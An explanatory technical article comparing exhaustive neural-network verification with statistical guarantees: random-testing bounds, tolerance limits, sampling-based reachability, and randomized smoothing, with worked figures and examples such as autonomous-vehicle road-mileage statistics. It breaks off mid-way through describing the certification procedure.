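# Statistical and probabilistic guarantees for neural networks with high-dimensional inputs

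## What exhaustive verification proves, and what a statistical guarantee proves instead

Neural network verification is the study of how to prove that a trained neural network behaves correctly on a whole set of inputs, rather than only on the examples its developers tested. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets from data. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph or the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and returns another list, which a program converts into a label or a command. The length of the input list is the input dimension. An aircraft collision-avoidance network may have an input dimension of five, while a photograph can have an input dimension above a hundred thousand. At that size, a proof that covers every possible input often requires too much computation.

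Researchers have therefore developed weaker, probabilistic guarantees that require much less computation. Most belong to three families. Randomized smoothing certifies a noisy, averaged version of the network. Rare-event estimation measures how often the network fails. Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to bound the rate of future errors. These guarantees mean quite different things, but they are easy to confuse because they all tend to come with a phrase such as "with 99% confidence".

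### The verification question

A verification problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a property, which is a requirement on the network's output. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, write the property as a score s(x), where s(x) ≥ 0 means that input x violates it. For a network that sorts pictures into classes, let zᵢ(x) be its output for class i, and let c be the class it gives to the original, unaltered picture. The score is then

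s(x) = max_{i ≠ c} zᵢ(x) − z_c(x),

the best output among the other classes minus the output for c. When the score reaches 0, another class has caught up and the label may change. The verification question is whether any x in the set has s(x) ≥ 0. An input that does is a counterexample.

The set often contains every input within a small distance of a known one. A perturbation v is a change added to that known input, and researchers usually measure its size by the largest change to any one coordinate (the ℓ∞ norm) or by Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm). Other sets cover a range of situations. The ACAS Xu benchmark, for example, has 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft, and its ten properties concern whole regions of positions, headings and speeds.

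A verifier is sound if it answers "no violation" only when the input set contains none, and complete if it answers "violation" only when a counterexample exists. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) points out that a "violation" answer from an incomplete verifier is inconclusive. Given enough time, a verifier that is both sound and complete will produce either a proof or a counterexample. The proof is a worst-case guarantee, meaning that it holds for every input in the set, and it needs no assumption about how often each input occurs.

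### How far exhaustive verification reaches

The most obvious way to answer the question is to try inputs one after another. Suppose that ten values per coordinate are enough. Webb and colleagues studied a network that uses six inputs to predict whether two cars will collide. Its grid has 10^6 points, which an ordinary computer can check quickly. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 coordinates, so its grid has 10^150,528 points, too many for any conceivable computer to check.

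Even checking the grid of a million points would not prove that a property holds, because the coordinates vary continuously and a violation can lie between the points. The regions that contain violations can be very small. Of the collision detector's 500 properties, 172 have counterexamples. Webb and colleagues drew 10^10 random inputs for each property, ten thousand times as many as the grid has points, and still found no violation for 8 of the 172.

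Complete verifiers avoid this problem by reasoning about whole regions of inputs at once, but the computation they need still grows. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The general problem is therefore NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Verifiers can still solve many particular cases. VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, had eight teams and 25 benchmarks in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks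 Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track within the time limits. It settled all 186 questions about ACAS Xu and all 18 about VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs.

The VGG-16 result is compatible with the claim that high-dimensional verification is infeasible, because each of the 18 questions concerns alterations to a single photograph, ranging from changes to one pixel up to changes to all of them, and a proof covers no other photograph. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. On two small vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters and 3,072 inputs, α,β-CROWN settled only 61.5% of the questions, although no pixel could change by more than 1/255 of its range. Another tool, ACT, returned proofs for all 200 questions, but the organizers marked ten of its answers on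 other benchmarks as incorrect, and the transformer benchmark's proposers warn that it may fail to expose an unsound verifier. Networks trained for certifiable robustness can also be hard to verify. On six of them, α,β-CROWN reached a 1,000-second limit on 2,994 of 60,000 questions.

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty altogether. A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces. With ℓ layers, at most n units in each hidden layer and input dimension d, the number of pieces can grow like n^((ℓ−1)d), which is exponential in the input dimension. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that going through the pieces one by one is essentially optimal in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long any algorithm must take to solve certain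 logic problems.

A verification method can be sound while the program that implements it contains mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organizers marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks run on numbers of finite precision. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary can appear or vanish with the details of the computation. An exhaustive proof is still far stronger than a test, but in practice it too depends on things outside the theorem, including the software and the arithmetic.

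### Where probability enters

One reason to accept a weaker guarantee is the amount of computation exhaustive verification requires. Another is that a yes-or-no answer can be uninformative. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) observe in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* that a single violating input invalidates an entire region, whether that input is isolated or part of a large unsafe area. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Such a network will almost certainly have some counterexamples, and the manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to use.

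Probability can enter a guarantee in three ways: the verifier may add noise, the inputs may be drawn from a distribution, and a finite sample may be unrepresentative by chance.

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the original network (the base classifier, f) on each copy and returns the most common answer. This procedure is itself a classifier, called the smoothed classifier g. A theorem converts the level of agreement among these answers into a certified radius, a distance around the input within which the prediction of g cannot change. The guarantee is worst-case despite the random noise, because it covers every perturbation inside that radius. However, it applies to g, and f may still fail on the same inputs.

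A distributional guarantee bounds the probability that the network fails on a random input. It requires an input distribution, which gives the probabilities with which inputs are assumed to occur or with which the verifier draws them. If X is an input drawn from this distribution, the failure probability is p = P(s(X) ≥ 0), and the guarantee is p ≤ ε, where ε is the tolerated failure rate. A failure rate of one in a million applies only to small changes to one photograph if the verifier draws perturbations uniformly from a small box around it, but applies to scenes the cars will encounter if the verifier draws photographs from the roads where they will drive.

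Whether a failure rate is the right measure depends mainly on where the bad inputs come from. If they arise by chance, their frequency determines how much harm they do, but an attacker who searches for them may need only one, however rare it is. Webb and colleagues concede that the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more against an effective adversary, and that counterexamples can even occupy a set with probability zero under the input distribution. In that case, p = 0 but the network is still not safe in the worst-case sense.

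The two measures can also rank networks in opposite orders. Baluta and colleagues describe two classifiers and one input. The first classifier has its nearest counterexample further away but misclassifies most of the surrounding inputs, while the second has a closer counterexample but misclassifies few. A worst-case analysis ranks the first higher. The second is the better choice for anyone who expects random disturbances or needs a base classifier for smoothing, which averages over the surrounding inputs.

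Nobody can compute p, or the exact behaviour of g, for a large network, so the verifier has to estimate them from a finite sample of runs. The error chance δ is the probability that an unrepresentative sample makes the procedure issue a false guarantee.

### Telling ε from δ

Suppose a company wants a guarantee that its network misreads at most one road sign in a thousand (ε = 0.001), and it uses a test procedure with a one in a hundred chance of error (δ = 0.01). Even if the guarantee is true, the company's cars could misread about a thousand of the next million signs. Repeating the test with a smaller δ would make the guarantee more trustworthy, but it would still allow about a thousand misreadings.

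Now suppose that a hundred other companies apply the same procedure to networks that all misread more than one sign in a thousand. On average, at most one of them will still obtain the guarantee. The parameter δ limits the probability that such a bad network passes, not the probability that a particular certificate is false. In this example every network is bad, so any certificate issued is false. To calculate the probability that a particular certificate is false, we would also need to know how common bad networks were before the test.

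Baluta and colleagues build both quantities into their definition of a sound statistical verifier, together with a small slack η. The verifier must return "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ if p ≤ ε, and "no" with at least the same probability if p > ε + η. A simple procedure based on Chernoff bounds, which limit how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true value, needs more than 12·ln(1/δ)/η² samples. With δ = 0.01 and η = 0.001, this comes to about 55 million samples, or over 1,000 hours on a graphics processor for one large image network. Baluta and colleagues designed their own tool to need fewer. Reducing δ to 0.0001 doubles the number of samples, while reducing η to 0.0001 multiplies it by a hundred. Because confidence is so much easier to increase than precision, a high confidence figure is weak evidence that a network is safe.

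Neither the confidence nor the fraction measures how bad a failure is. Marzari and colleagues start from a classical 1942 result of the same form, which guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that at most a chosen fraction of inputs will fall outside bounds estimated from a sample. They note that those inputs may exceed the bounds by any amount.

### Four guarantees side by side

The table compares an exhaustive proof with the three statistical guarantees. A conformal bound comes from a calibration set, the held-out examples used to set a threshold after training. The bound requires the calibration examples and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution.

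| Guarantee | Held in the worst case | Averaged | Assumed about inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive proof | Every input in the stated set, for the original network | Nothing | Deployed inputs lie in the set; their frequencies do not matter |
| Smoothing certificate | Every perturbation within the certified radius of one input, for the smoothed classifier | The base classifier's answers over the added noise; the estimate can fail with chance δ | The perturbation is smaller than the radius; no input distribution |
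| Failure-rate estimate | Nothing | Violations over the input distribution; the estimate also depends on the luck of the sample | Deployed inputs follow the distribution from which the verifier sampled |
| Conformal bound | No individual input | Errors over new inputs and, in the basic form, over the draw of the calibration set | New inputs and calibration examples are exchangeable |

Some tools combine these approaches. NNV, a Vanderbilt University verifier entered in the 2026 competition, computes exact or conservative bounds where it can and also offers a conformal method for larger networks. Marzari and colleagues insert sampled estimates into an otherwise formal calculation. Their result is a worst-case statement about every input in a region, but it holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99%.

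## Random testing: what a sample bounds and what it can miss

The simplest way to bound a network's failure probability p is to run the network on randomly drawn inputs and look for violations. If there are none, a short calculation converts the number of tests into a guarantee that p ≤ ε. The calculation works for networks of any size, but the guarantee leaves out much that a safety engineer might want to know.

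### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that a tester draws n inputs independently from the input distribution. Each one passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If the network is worse than the tolerated failure rate, so that p > ε, this probability is below (1 − ε)^n. The tester therefore chooses n large enough that

(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, or equivalently n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε)),

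and certifies the network only if every test passes. A network with p > ε then obtains a certificate with probability at most δ. For small ε the required number is close to ln(1/δ)/ε.

With δ = 0.001, bounding the failure rate at one in a thousand takes 6,905 passing tests, and bounding it at one in a billion takes about 6.9 billion. At a thousand tests per second, that is about seven seconds of testing for the first bound and eighty days for the second.

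The input dimension does not appear in the formula. An aircraft network with five inputs and an image classifier with 150,528 inputs both need 6,905 tests, because each test yields only a pass or a fail, and the chance of n passes in a row depends on p alone. The number of parameters and the architecture do not affect the number of tests either, although each test takes longer on a larger network.

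A good network can easily fail to earn the certificate. If its true failure probability is one in ten thousand, ten times better than required, it has an even chance of failing at least one of the 6,905 tests. To pass nine times out of ten, it needs a failure probability of about 1.5 in 100,000. A tester who expects an occasional failure can allow for one by raising the number of tests to about 9,230, but must decide this before testing starts. Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. If a developer repairs the network after each failure and tries again with fresh inputs, the chance that one of ten bad versions earns a certificate is almost 1%, compared with 0.1% for a single bad version.

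The protection a certified failure rate gives depends on how often people will use the system. Over a billion uses, a rate of one in a thousand permits a million failures on average, and a rate of one in a billion permits one. Certifying a failure rate of ε takes about 6.9/ε tests, so keeping the expected number of failures to one takes about seven times as many tests as the system will have uses. For a product with a billion uses a day, certifying one day of use would take about seven billion tests, equal to a week of its worldwide traffic.

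### A driving test of 275 million miles

The same arithmetic applies to road tests, with a mile in place of a test and a death in place of a violation. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the required distance is three divided by the tolerated death rate. Engineering.com's *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the American rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they do no worse. The full report, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, concluded that the test fleets of the time would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive far enough.

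Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is close to RAND's figure of 275 million miles, but the mileage alone does not show that the cars meet the standard for deaths, because RAND's figure assumes no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars are no worse than the average driver.

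The evidence is much stronger for injuries because they are far more common. Waymo counts 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That works out to about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,026 predicted by the human benchmark. Chance cannot plausibly explain so large a gap, so the remaining doubts concern the benchmark and the choice of roads. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). However, Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception.

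On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Waymo had already taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May. The department called the driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway driving in all five areas where it was available (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

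The low crash rate is consistent with the freeway ban because an average over all miles gives little weight to rare situations. Suppose a car encounters a closed construction zone once in a million miles and drives into it every time. That fault adds only one incident per million miles to its record. If the company sends more cars onto roads with closures, the number of incidents rises without any change in the software.

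Road miles also violate two assumptions of the zero-failure bound. The bound assumes that tests are independent, but three cars that enter the same road closure probably do so because of the same fault. It also assumes that the system is fixed, but a company improves its software as the miles accumulate. Strictly speaking, each change restarts the count unless the company can argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one in every respect that matters.

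### Getting more from each test

Recording only whether each input passes or fails discards most of the information in a test. If the tester records each score s(x) and keeps the largest, the same calculation gives a bound on future scores. With 6,905 draws and 99.9% confidence, at most one future input in a thousand will score higher than the largest score in the sample. Statisticians call such a bound a tolerance limit. Unlike the zero-failure test, this method always produces a guarantee, though the limit may be above zero, where scores count as failures.

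*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolbox based on this idea and compares two ways of choosing the sample size. For 99.9% confidence, estimating the whole distribution of scores to within 0.1 percentage points takes 3,800,452 samples. Keeping only the largest score takes 12,510 by the toolbox's general formula, though the direct calculation above shows that 6,905 are enough. None of these sample sizes depends on the input dimension.

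The smaller sample can give a much looser limit. In one example, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues fed a small network random inputs from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces enormous values, and sought a circle containing 99.9% of the outputs. The large sample gave a radius of about 767, and the small one about 16,221. The large sample's circle is far more informative, although its guarantee is slightly weaker. The estimate can be off by 0.1 percentage points, so the circle is guaranteed to contain only 99.8% of the outputs.

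#### One sample for every threshold

The zero-failure bound covers one property that the tester has fixed in advance, but people often want to choose a threshold after seeing the results. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) provides a guarantee that covers a whole family of robustness properties at once, so it remains valid when the tester chooses the threshold this way.

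They reduce each sampled input to two numbers: the network's confidence in its answer, and the input's robustness, which is the distance to the nearest altered version that receives a different label. A separate program, the robustness oracle, measures this distance. Each input becomes a point in a plane, however many coordinates it had originally. For a confidence level κ and a distance ρ, the counterexamples are the inputs with confidence at least κ and robustness below ρ, which occupy one corner of the plane.

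Blohm and colleagues then draw enough inputs to form an ε-net, a finite sample with at least one point in every region of a chosen family whose probability is at least ε. If a corner contains no sampled point, its probability is below ε. This holds for all corners simultaneously, so the tester may choose κ and ρ after seeing the data. The number of points needed depends on the family's VC dimension, a measure of its complexity defined as the size of the largest set of points from which the family can pick out every subset. For corners of a plane, the VC dimension is 2.

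With ε = δ = 0.01, their formula gives about 6,800 points. Testing one fixed property would need 459, so choosing freely among all thresholds requires about fifteen times as many samples.

A bound on the probability that an input combines high confidence with low robustness can still mislead if few inputs are that confident. Suppose this probability is below 1%, but only 20% of inputs reach the confidence level. The failure rate among confident inputs could then be as high as 5%. Blohm and colleagues therefore use the same sample to find confidence levels that at least a share p_min of inputs reach, and their final bound on this failure rate is ε/p_min. Estimating both quantities at once raises the required sample size to about 7,000. Stricter settings require many more images. With ε = 0.0001 and p_min = 0.01, which bounds the failure rate among confident inputs at 1%, they needed 989,534.

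Blohm and colleagues tested the method on 40 networks for handwritten digits and small colour photographs, the largest with about 9.5 million parameters. In 211 of 230 trials, results on separate test images were consistent with the guarantee at every confidence level. The 19 failures are more than expected for a δ of 0.01, although the check is noisy because it takes the worst result over many confidence levels. The researchers point to another cause. They had too few real images, so they added random noise to the ones they had, and the resulting distribution may not match that of the test images. Several of the failures came from a single split of the data.

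The certificate's meaning also depends on the oracle. Some trials used an attack program that makes many small changes to an image and reports the first misclassified version. A closer misclassified version may exist, so these certificates cover only robustness to that attack. Other trials used a formal verifier, which proves that an image's label stays the same within a stated distance. These certificates combine a distributional guarantee over inputs with a worst-case guarantee over small changes to each input. This is considerably more useful against an attacker than a plain failure rate, but it requires a proof for every sampled image. For one digit-recognition network with 1.66 million parameters, a verification run with 31,635 images took about four hours.

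#### Sampled limits inside a formal verifier

Tolerance limits can also speed up a proof. Many formal verifiers enclose each ReLU between two straight lines and carry the linear bounds through the network. To draw the lines, the verifier needs the range of inputs the ReLU can receive. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the ReLU is linear over it and no approximation is necessary. If the range includes zero, a wider range makes the lines looser, and the error accumulates from layer to layer.

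PT-LiRPA, the method of Marzari and colleagues, estimates these ranges by running random inputs from the region through the network, 350,000 in most of the experiments, and recording the smallest and largest value that reaches each unit. The sampled range can never be wider than the true one, so the final bounds usually become tighter. They may also become wrong, because an unsampled input can push a unit outside its sampled range. In a small example with two inputs, the true minimum of the output is −33.0. A standard verifier proves a lower bound of −42.0, and the sampled ranges tighten it to −34.4.

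The first of Marzari and colleagues' two guarantees for the method uses only tolerance limits. With a chosen confidence, the final bound holds for at least a chosen fraction of the region. This guarantee is distributional, although the calculation around it looks like a worst-case proof. Their sample-size formula is slightly too optimistic because it covers only one end of a range, while the method uses both. Covering 99.9% of inputs with 99.9% confidence requires 6,905 samples for one end and about 9,230 for both.

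The second guarantee covers every input in the region. To obtain it, the method widens each range by a margin calculated from the gap between the two most extreme sampled values and the shape of the distribution near its end. The calculation uses extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the largest observations in a sample to larger, unobserved values. If each end of a range is wrong with probability at most q and the network has m units, all the ranges are correct with probability at least 1 − 2mq.

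On seven networks, with ten images each, PT-LiRPA certified perturbations up to 3.62 times as large as those certified by a standard verifier, and up to 3.31 times as large as those certified by an earlier probabilistic verifier. It also certified larger perturbations than randomized smoothing on six of the seven networks. Smoothing did better on one of the two networks for colour photographs, but smoothing's certificates apply to the smoothed classifier rather than the original network. On two harder sets of problems from the verification competition, PT-LiRPA decided all eight problems that α,β-CROWN had left undecided, and total time fell from about 50 minutes to 14. On two easier sets, it gave the same answers as α,β-CROWN and saved little or no time.

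A larger certified perturbation does not by itself show that the method works, because an overly optimistic bound would also certify more. Marzari and colleagues compared the result with an exact calculation for one image and one network, and all ten output ranges were correct. There is no such check for the eight additional answers.

There are also reasons to doubt that the stated 99% always holds. If a first-layer unit weights all 784 pixels of a digit image equally, and each pixel varies independently within a small interval, the unit's largest possible input is about 48 standard deviations from the average, while 350,000 random samples will rarely go beyond five. The margin has to cover the difference, but its formula is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples. The verifier also splits hard problems into smaller regions and samples each one again. Each new round of sampling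 adds its own chance of error, which the single-round figure of 1 − 2mq does not include.

PT-LiRPA's certificate therefore reads like a proof for every input but depends on a statistical extrapolation. It is reasonable to use when a formal verifier returns no result, but it should not replace a completed proof.

### Finding every region takes exponentially many samples

Marzari and colleagues also derive a bound on the sampling error that does not rely on extreme value theory. It requires only that the network's values change no faster than a known rate, but they acknowledge that it may become too loose to be useful in high dimensions. This is because a sample is sure to come close to the worst input only if it has a point near every possible input, and the number of points needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

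Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, prove that no way of using random samples avoids this growth. They study the reachable set of a moving system, such as a robot. This set contains every state the system can be in after a given time if it starts somewhere in a given initial set. Engineers compare the reachable set with the unsafe states, such as those in which the robot hits a wall.

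Many sampling methods guarantee that the estimated reachable set misses outcomes with a total probability of at most ε, where ε is small. Liu and colleagues point out that the missed outcomes may still lie far from everything in the estimate. For example, a robot could turn left from most starting positions but turn right, into a wall, from one in ten thousand. Its reachable set has two branches, and an estimate that omits the right-hand branch satisfies the guarantee with ε = 0.001 but misses the collision.

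They therefore ask for a stronger kind of accuracy. Every point of the true set must lie within distance r of the estimate, and every point of the estimate must lie within r of the true set. Let n now be the number of dimensions of the state, and let R be the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set. Nearby starting points may move apart over time, by a factor of at most e^(LT), where L limits the rate of separation and T is the elapsed time. Any method that achieves accuracy r with probability at least 1 − δ on every system of this kind needs at least

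N = (1/2) · (e^(LT) R / 2r)^n · ln(1/(2δ))

independent samples. The proof constructs two systems whose reachable sets differ by more than 2r in one small region. With fewer samples, the data from the two look too similar for any method to tell them apart reliably, so whatever estimate it returns will be wrong for one of them too often.

When the required accuracy is a tenth of the initial set's radius (R/r = 10), δ = 0.01 and there is no stretching (LT = 0), the bound is about 3 × 10^4 samples in 6 dimensions and about 2 × 10^14 in 20. If the motion can stretch distances by a factor of e, the bound rises by a factor of about 400 in 6 dimensions and 500 million in 20. A zero-failure test with ε = δ = 0.01 needs only 459 samples in either case, because it does not have to detect small regions. In 20 dimensions, a ball with a tenth of another's radius has 10^−20 of its volume, so a region of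 that size has practically no effect on a failure rate.

The theorem is about the hardest systems in a broad class, and a particular system may be easier. It also assumes independent samples, so it does not rule out targeted sampling, which uses earlier results to decide where to sample next. Liu and colleagues tested one such method on simulated robot arms with two, three and four joints, whose states have 4, 6 and 8 dimensions. Under uniform sampling, the measured trends imply that halving the error takes about 12 times as many samples in 4 dimensions and 65 times as many in 8. With targeted sampling, these factors are lower, at about 7 and 23, but still increase with dimension.

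Other researchers use conformal prediction to build reachable sets from far fewer samples, but their guarantees are about probability rather than distance. Such guarantees suit an operator who wants few accidents on average, but not one who must rule out the right-hand branch.

### Why a rare failure can still be close

In high dimensions, a failure that random testing almost never finds can still be easy for an attacker to reach, and a classical theorem about Gaussian noise shows why.

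Suppose that a tester adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of an image, and that the network fails on a set A of noisy images with probability p. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and write p = Φ(−a). The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that the inputs within distance t of A have total probability at least

Φ(t/σ − a).

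When t = aσ, this equals Φ(0), or one half, so at least half of all noisy images lie within aσ of a failure. For p = 10^−6, a is 4.75, and at least 99% of noisy images lie within 7.08σ of a failure.

The noise itself is much longer. Its length in d dimensions is close to σ√d, which is 388σ for an image with 150,528 coordinates. An attacker who starts from a typical noisy image thus needs a change only about 1.2% as long as the noise. If σ is 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the attacker spreads the change evenly, each coordinate moves by about 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

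The theorem holds for failure sets of any shape. In the extreme case, the network fails whenever the noise in one particular direction exceeds 4.75σ. The noise in any single direction is normal with standard deviation σ, however many other directions there are, so this happens once in a million draws. The noise vector is long because it is spread over 150,528 directions, but almost none of it points towards the failure. An attacker can put the whole change into that one direction. No failure set with the same probability is farther from the noisy images than this flat-edged one, so at least half of the noisy images lie within 4.75σ of any such set.

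For each limit on the failure probability, the table gives the number of passing tests needed to certify it with δ = 0.001. It also gives the distance within which at least half of all noisy inputs would have a failure if the true probability equalled that limit. Running more tests increases this distance only slightly.

| Certified failure probability | Passing tests needed | Distance to a failure |
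|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 6,905 | 3.09σ |
| 10^−6 | 6.9 million | 4.75σ |
| 10^−9 | 6.9 billion | 6.00σ |
| 10^−12 | 6.9 trillion | 7.03σ |

From the second row to the third, the number of tests grows a thousandfold, while the distance grows by about a quarter. Splitting, which reaches rare failures in stages, can estimate such small probabilities with far fewer runs, but it does not change the distances. A tester would need to certify a failure probability below 10^−32,000 to rule out failures within 388σ of half the noisy inputs.

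A certificate that p ≤ 10^−6 does not imply that any failures exist, and if p is exactly zero, the theorem gives no distance to a failure. The theorem also concerns typical noisy images rather than the clean photograph at the centre. The network might fail only when the noise vector is unusually long, above about 391σ. These failures would be far from the clean photograph in every direction, but within a few σ of most noisy versions. A failure rate therefore cannot establish whether a given photograph has a nearby counterexample, which requires a separate argument.

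A nearby failure is dangerous only if an attacker can also find it. An attacker who has the network can calculate the gradient of the violation score, which is the direction in which a small change raises the score fastest. In the flat-edged example, the gradient points at the failure from every input, so one calculation is enough to find a failure that would otherwise take about a million random tests. Real networks are less regular, and attack programs usually take many small steps and sometimes miss. They still use information about the network that random testing leaves unused.

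Sampling and attack results seem to be related in practice. Baluta and colleagues looked for the largest perturbation size at which failures remain too rare for uniform sampling to detect easily, and found that it correlates strongly with the distances at which prominent attacks succeed. This correlation makes sampling useful for comparing the robustness of two networks, but it does not establish a safe distance for either.

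A failure rate is useful for sensor noise, weather and other chance disturbances. But an adversary chooses inputs that make the network fail, so these inputs no longer follow the distribution on which the rate depends. A guarantee against an adversary has to cover every perturbation up to some size, no matter how rarely random sampling would produce it.

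## Randomized smoothing: how noisy copies of an input yield a certificate

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against every perturbation up to a certain size, for networks of any size and architecture. The guarantee holds for the smoothed classifier g, which takes a vote among the base classifier f's answers on noisy copies of the input. Earlier researchers had proved that g resists small perturbations, but their guarantees were looser than necessary. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the strongest guarantee possible from the votes alone, and most later work builds on it.

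Let Z be Gaussian noise that changes every coordinate of the input independently, with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + Z) = c) is largest.

A small perturbation may change f's answer on a single image. It affects g less, because it only moves the centre of a cloud of noisy copies. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much. The theorem gives how far the centre can move before the majority might change.

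### Why the worst classifier is a half-space

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and f classifies a share p_A > 1/2 of the noisy copies of x as A. If an attacker adds a perturbation v to x, g still outputs A as long as f classifies more than half of the noisy copies of x + v as A.

Nobody can describe in detail how a large network behaves on all these copies, so Cohen and colleagues consider every possible classifier that outputs A on at least a fraction p_A of the copies of x. Among these, they look for the one that outputs A least often on the copies of x + v. If even that classifier outputs A on a majority of the copies of x + v, so does f.

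To find it, compare how densely the two clouds cover each point z. The density of the cloud around x + v, divided by the density of the cloud around x, is

exp( v·(z − x)/σ² − ‖v‖²/(2σ²) ).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of v, and it grows with that distance. The worst classifier answers A on a set of points that has probability p_A before the shift and as little probability as possible after it. This set therefore consists of the points with the lowest ratios, which are all the points on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to v. Such a region is called a half-space.

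Among sets with the same probability before the shift, the half-space gives the smallest share of A answers after it. Any other such set must leave out part of the half-space and include an equally probable part beyond the boundary. The ratio of the shifted density to the original density is higher everywhere beyond the boundary than inside it, so this exchange can only increase the share of A answers after the shift. The argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best way to tell two distributions apart.

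The rest of the proof is one-dimensional. The noise in the direction of v is normal with standard deviation σ, so a half-space with probability p_A has its boundary at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. The perturbation moves the centre of the cloud towards this boundary by ‖v‖, and the share of A answers falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖v‖/σ).

The share stays above one half until the centre reaches the boundary, so the certified radius is

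R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

For example, let σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9. At worst, a perturbation of length 0.25 can lower the share of A answers to 78%, one of length 0.5 can lower it to 61%, and one of length 0.64, the certified radius, can lower it to 50%.

The half-space is also the extreme case in the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. This inequality implies that if the error rate is one in a thousand, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 3.09σ of an error. Yet at that error rate, no perturbation shorter than 3.09σ changes g's answer. Both are true because pushing one noisy copy into an error changes only one vote, and changing g's answer requires a single perturbation that pushes about half of all the copies into errors at once.

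### Several classes, and why the radius is tight

With more than two classes, let p_B be the largest share of votes for any class other than A. In the worst case, a perturbation lowers the share of A as before and raises the share of the runner-up to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖v‖/σ). The two shares meet at

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If p_B = 1 − p_A, the general formula gives the two-class radius. It can also certify an answer that lacks a majority. If A gets 40% of the votes and no other class gets more than 10%, the radius is 0.51σ, while the two-class formula gives no certificate.

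Most implementations still use the two-class formula because it needs only one estimated probability. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) explain that the general formula requires bounds on all the classes at once, so the allowed error probability δ must be divided among them. They found that some earlier papers had divided it incorrectly, which makes the stated confidence too high. Their method groups the unlikely classes so fewer bounds have to share δ.

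Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. For any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier has the same shares at x but makes g change its answer. The real f may be much better than this worst case. Suppose f answers B only in a narrow band around x, and slightly less than half of the noisy copies fall in the band. Moving x in any direction reduces the vote for B, so g answers A everywhere. But the certified radius at x is close to zero because the vote for A there is barely above one half.

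### The certification procedure

A computer cannot calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it with a procedure called CERTIFY. It has three steps:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most common answer as a guess.
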